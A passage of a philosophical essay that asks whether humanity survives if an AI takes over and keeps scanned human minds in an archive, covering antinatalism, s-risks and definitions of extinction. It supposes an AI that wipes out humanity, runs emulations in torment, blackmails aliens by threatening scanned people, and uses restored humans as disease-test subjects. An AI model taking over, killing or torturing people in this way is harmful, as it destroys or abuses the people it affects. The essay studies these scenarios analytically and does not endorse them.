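Some people think extinction would be an improvement. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes the antinatalist position that we are obligated to let humanity end, even if the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. David Benatar, its best-known defender, argues that the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Benatar wants people to stop having children, but he condemns extinction by killing. He would presumably regard the takeover as a monstrous crime and the sealed archive afterwards as better than the world we have.

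Running the scans would also raise for an antinatalist the question of whether doing so creates new people. If Alice, a scanned person, survives as an emulation, waking her creates nobody. If she doesn't, each run of her scan brings someone new into existence, which antinatalists object to, and the same would be true of every other scan in the sampled archive.

Toby Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to prolong the species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. Impartial reasons may favour continuing for now, but he expects that they will eventually favour ending the species. On this view, a population of scanned minds running on computers could retain most of what matters if people survive scanning, because the people with those attachments would still exist.

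### Archives worse than extinction

People in an archive could also suffer more than anybody ever has. Researchers call the possibility of suffering on an enormous scale an s-risk, short for "suffering risk" or "risk of astronomical suffering". *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes an older definition that required vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Taken literally, that could have covered a happy, galaxy-wide civilization whose members sometimes had headaches. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on these risks, later changed the definition to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", judged relative to expected future suffering.

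Extinction doesn't rule out a catastrophe of this kind. The same post gives the example of an AI that wipes out humanity and then runs huge numbers of detailed simulations containing sentient beings. An archive would give the AI scanned minds to put in those simulations.

The suffering could build up quickly. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and if they lived for thirty years on average, that is roughly three trillion years of human life. Eight billion emulations would pass that total in less than four centuries at normal speed, or in less than five months at a thousand times that speed. Counting animals, as the older definition does, would make the threshold much higher, but an AI with a large share of a galaxy's energy could also run many copies of each scan.

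The worry that an AI would make archived minds suffer depends on several assumptions. The emulations must be conscious. The AI must have a reason to run them in painful conditions, on a large scale or for a long time. It must also stay in control, because anyone who took over the archive could stop the runs. The emulated people could not stop the runs themselves, and death would not end their suffering as it would a tortured prisoner's, because the AI could repeatedly restore them from a saved state.

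An AI might run the scans to learn how humans behave when they are desperate, perhaps to predict how aliens would, and it could restart the same frightened person thousands of times with small changes. It might also use the scans for blackmail. If aliens cared enough about humans to buy their scans, the AI could refuse to sell and threaten to torture the scanned people unless it got something more valuable. The aliens' concern would then give the AI a reason to hurt the people in the archive as well as a reason to preserve them.

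For most purposes an AI might have for scans, however, it wouldn't need to make anyone suffer. It can study a brain's memories as data without running the brain. An AI that plans to sell scanned people has reason to keep them in good condition, and threatening to hurt them is useless if the target has a firm policy of ignoring blackmail. Because an AI could design other minds to torment, the archive makes the most difference, as with restoration, where somebody cares about these particular people or about humans as such.

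A small chance of a terrible outcome can outweigh a large chance of a good one if the terrible one lasts much longer. Suppose 99% of the AIs that run an archive give everyone a pleasant century, and 1% keep everyone in misery for a million years. Each scanned person can then expect 99 good years and 10,000 terrible ones, and would be better off if the scan were destroyed. If the kind AIs also run people for a million years, the expectation is 990,000 good years against the same 10,000 terrible ones. Whether the archive is worse than nothing on average depends on whether cruel runs would be longer or larger than kind ones, and on how much happiness it takes to make up for torture. Someone who gives suffering enough extra weight will prefer no archive on almost any estimate.

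Nobody has evidence about these odds. Cruel runs may be larger, since a blackmailer chooses the scale to frighten its victim. But they may also be rare, since blackmail requires a victim who cares about humans and can't prevent the torture.

### Whether "humanity survived" is good news

Suppose a century after the takeover the AI grows each scanned person a new body from her own frozen cells and restores her mind from the scan. It uses these people to test diseases. It lets them have children because it needs more subjects, and when someone dies it makes her another body. These human organisms are alive and reproducing, and they remember our world. Humanity exists on nearly every definition, and the people who lived through the takeover have survived on most theories that allow a person to survive in a new body. But anybody who cared about them would wish the AI had destroyed the scans.

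Finneron-Burns would not say that humanity had survived here. She counts a "Hell on Earth", in which every human lives a wretched life, as the end of humanity because nobody flourishes. Under her definition, humanity's survival is always good news. But it would be strange to tell the people in the laboratory that humanity has not survived, when they could reasonably expect others to rescue them because they are part of humanity.

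Suppose that the AI never makes another human body. It hosts everyone in a simulated world, and after a few years gives them control of that world and the computers that run it. They have children, argue about politics and finish old novels. *Homo sapiens* is extinct by the Red List's definition and will stay that way, Metaculus would resolve its question as extinction, and Finneron-Burns would agree. Yet if emulations are conscious, most of what makes being extinct bad hasn't happened, because their society has new generations and a history, and still honours its dead.

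People would miss their bodies, and nothing could make up for the terror of the takeover. How much more was lost depends on whether people survive being scanned. If Olson is right that people are organisms, the AI murdered eight billion of them. If he is wrong, and the robots reached nearly everyone in time, the takeover could have ended our species while killing fewer people than the roughly 60 million who die in an ordinary year.
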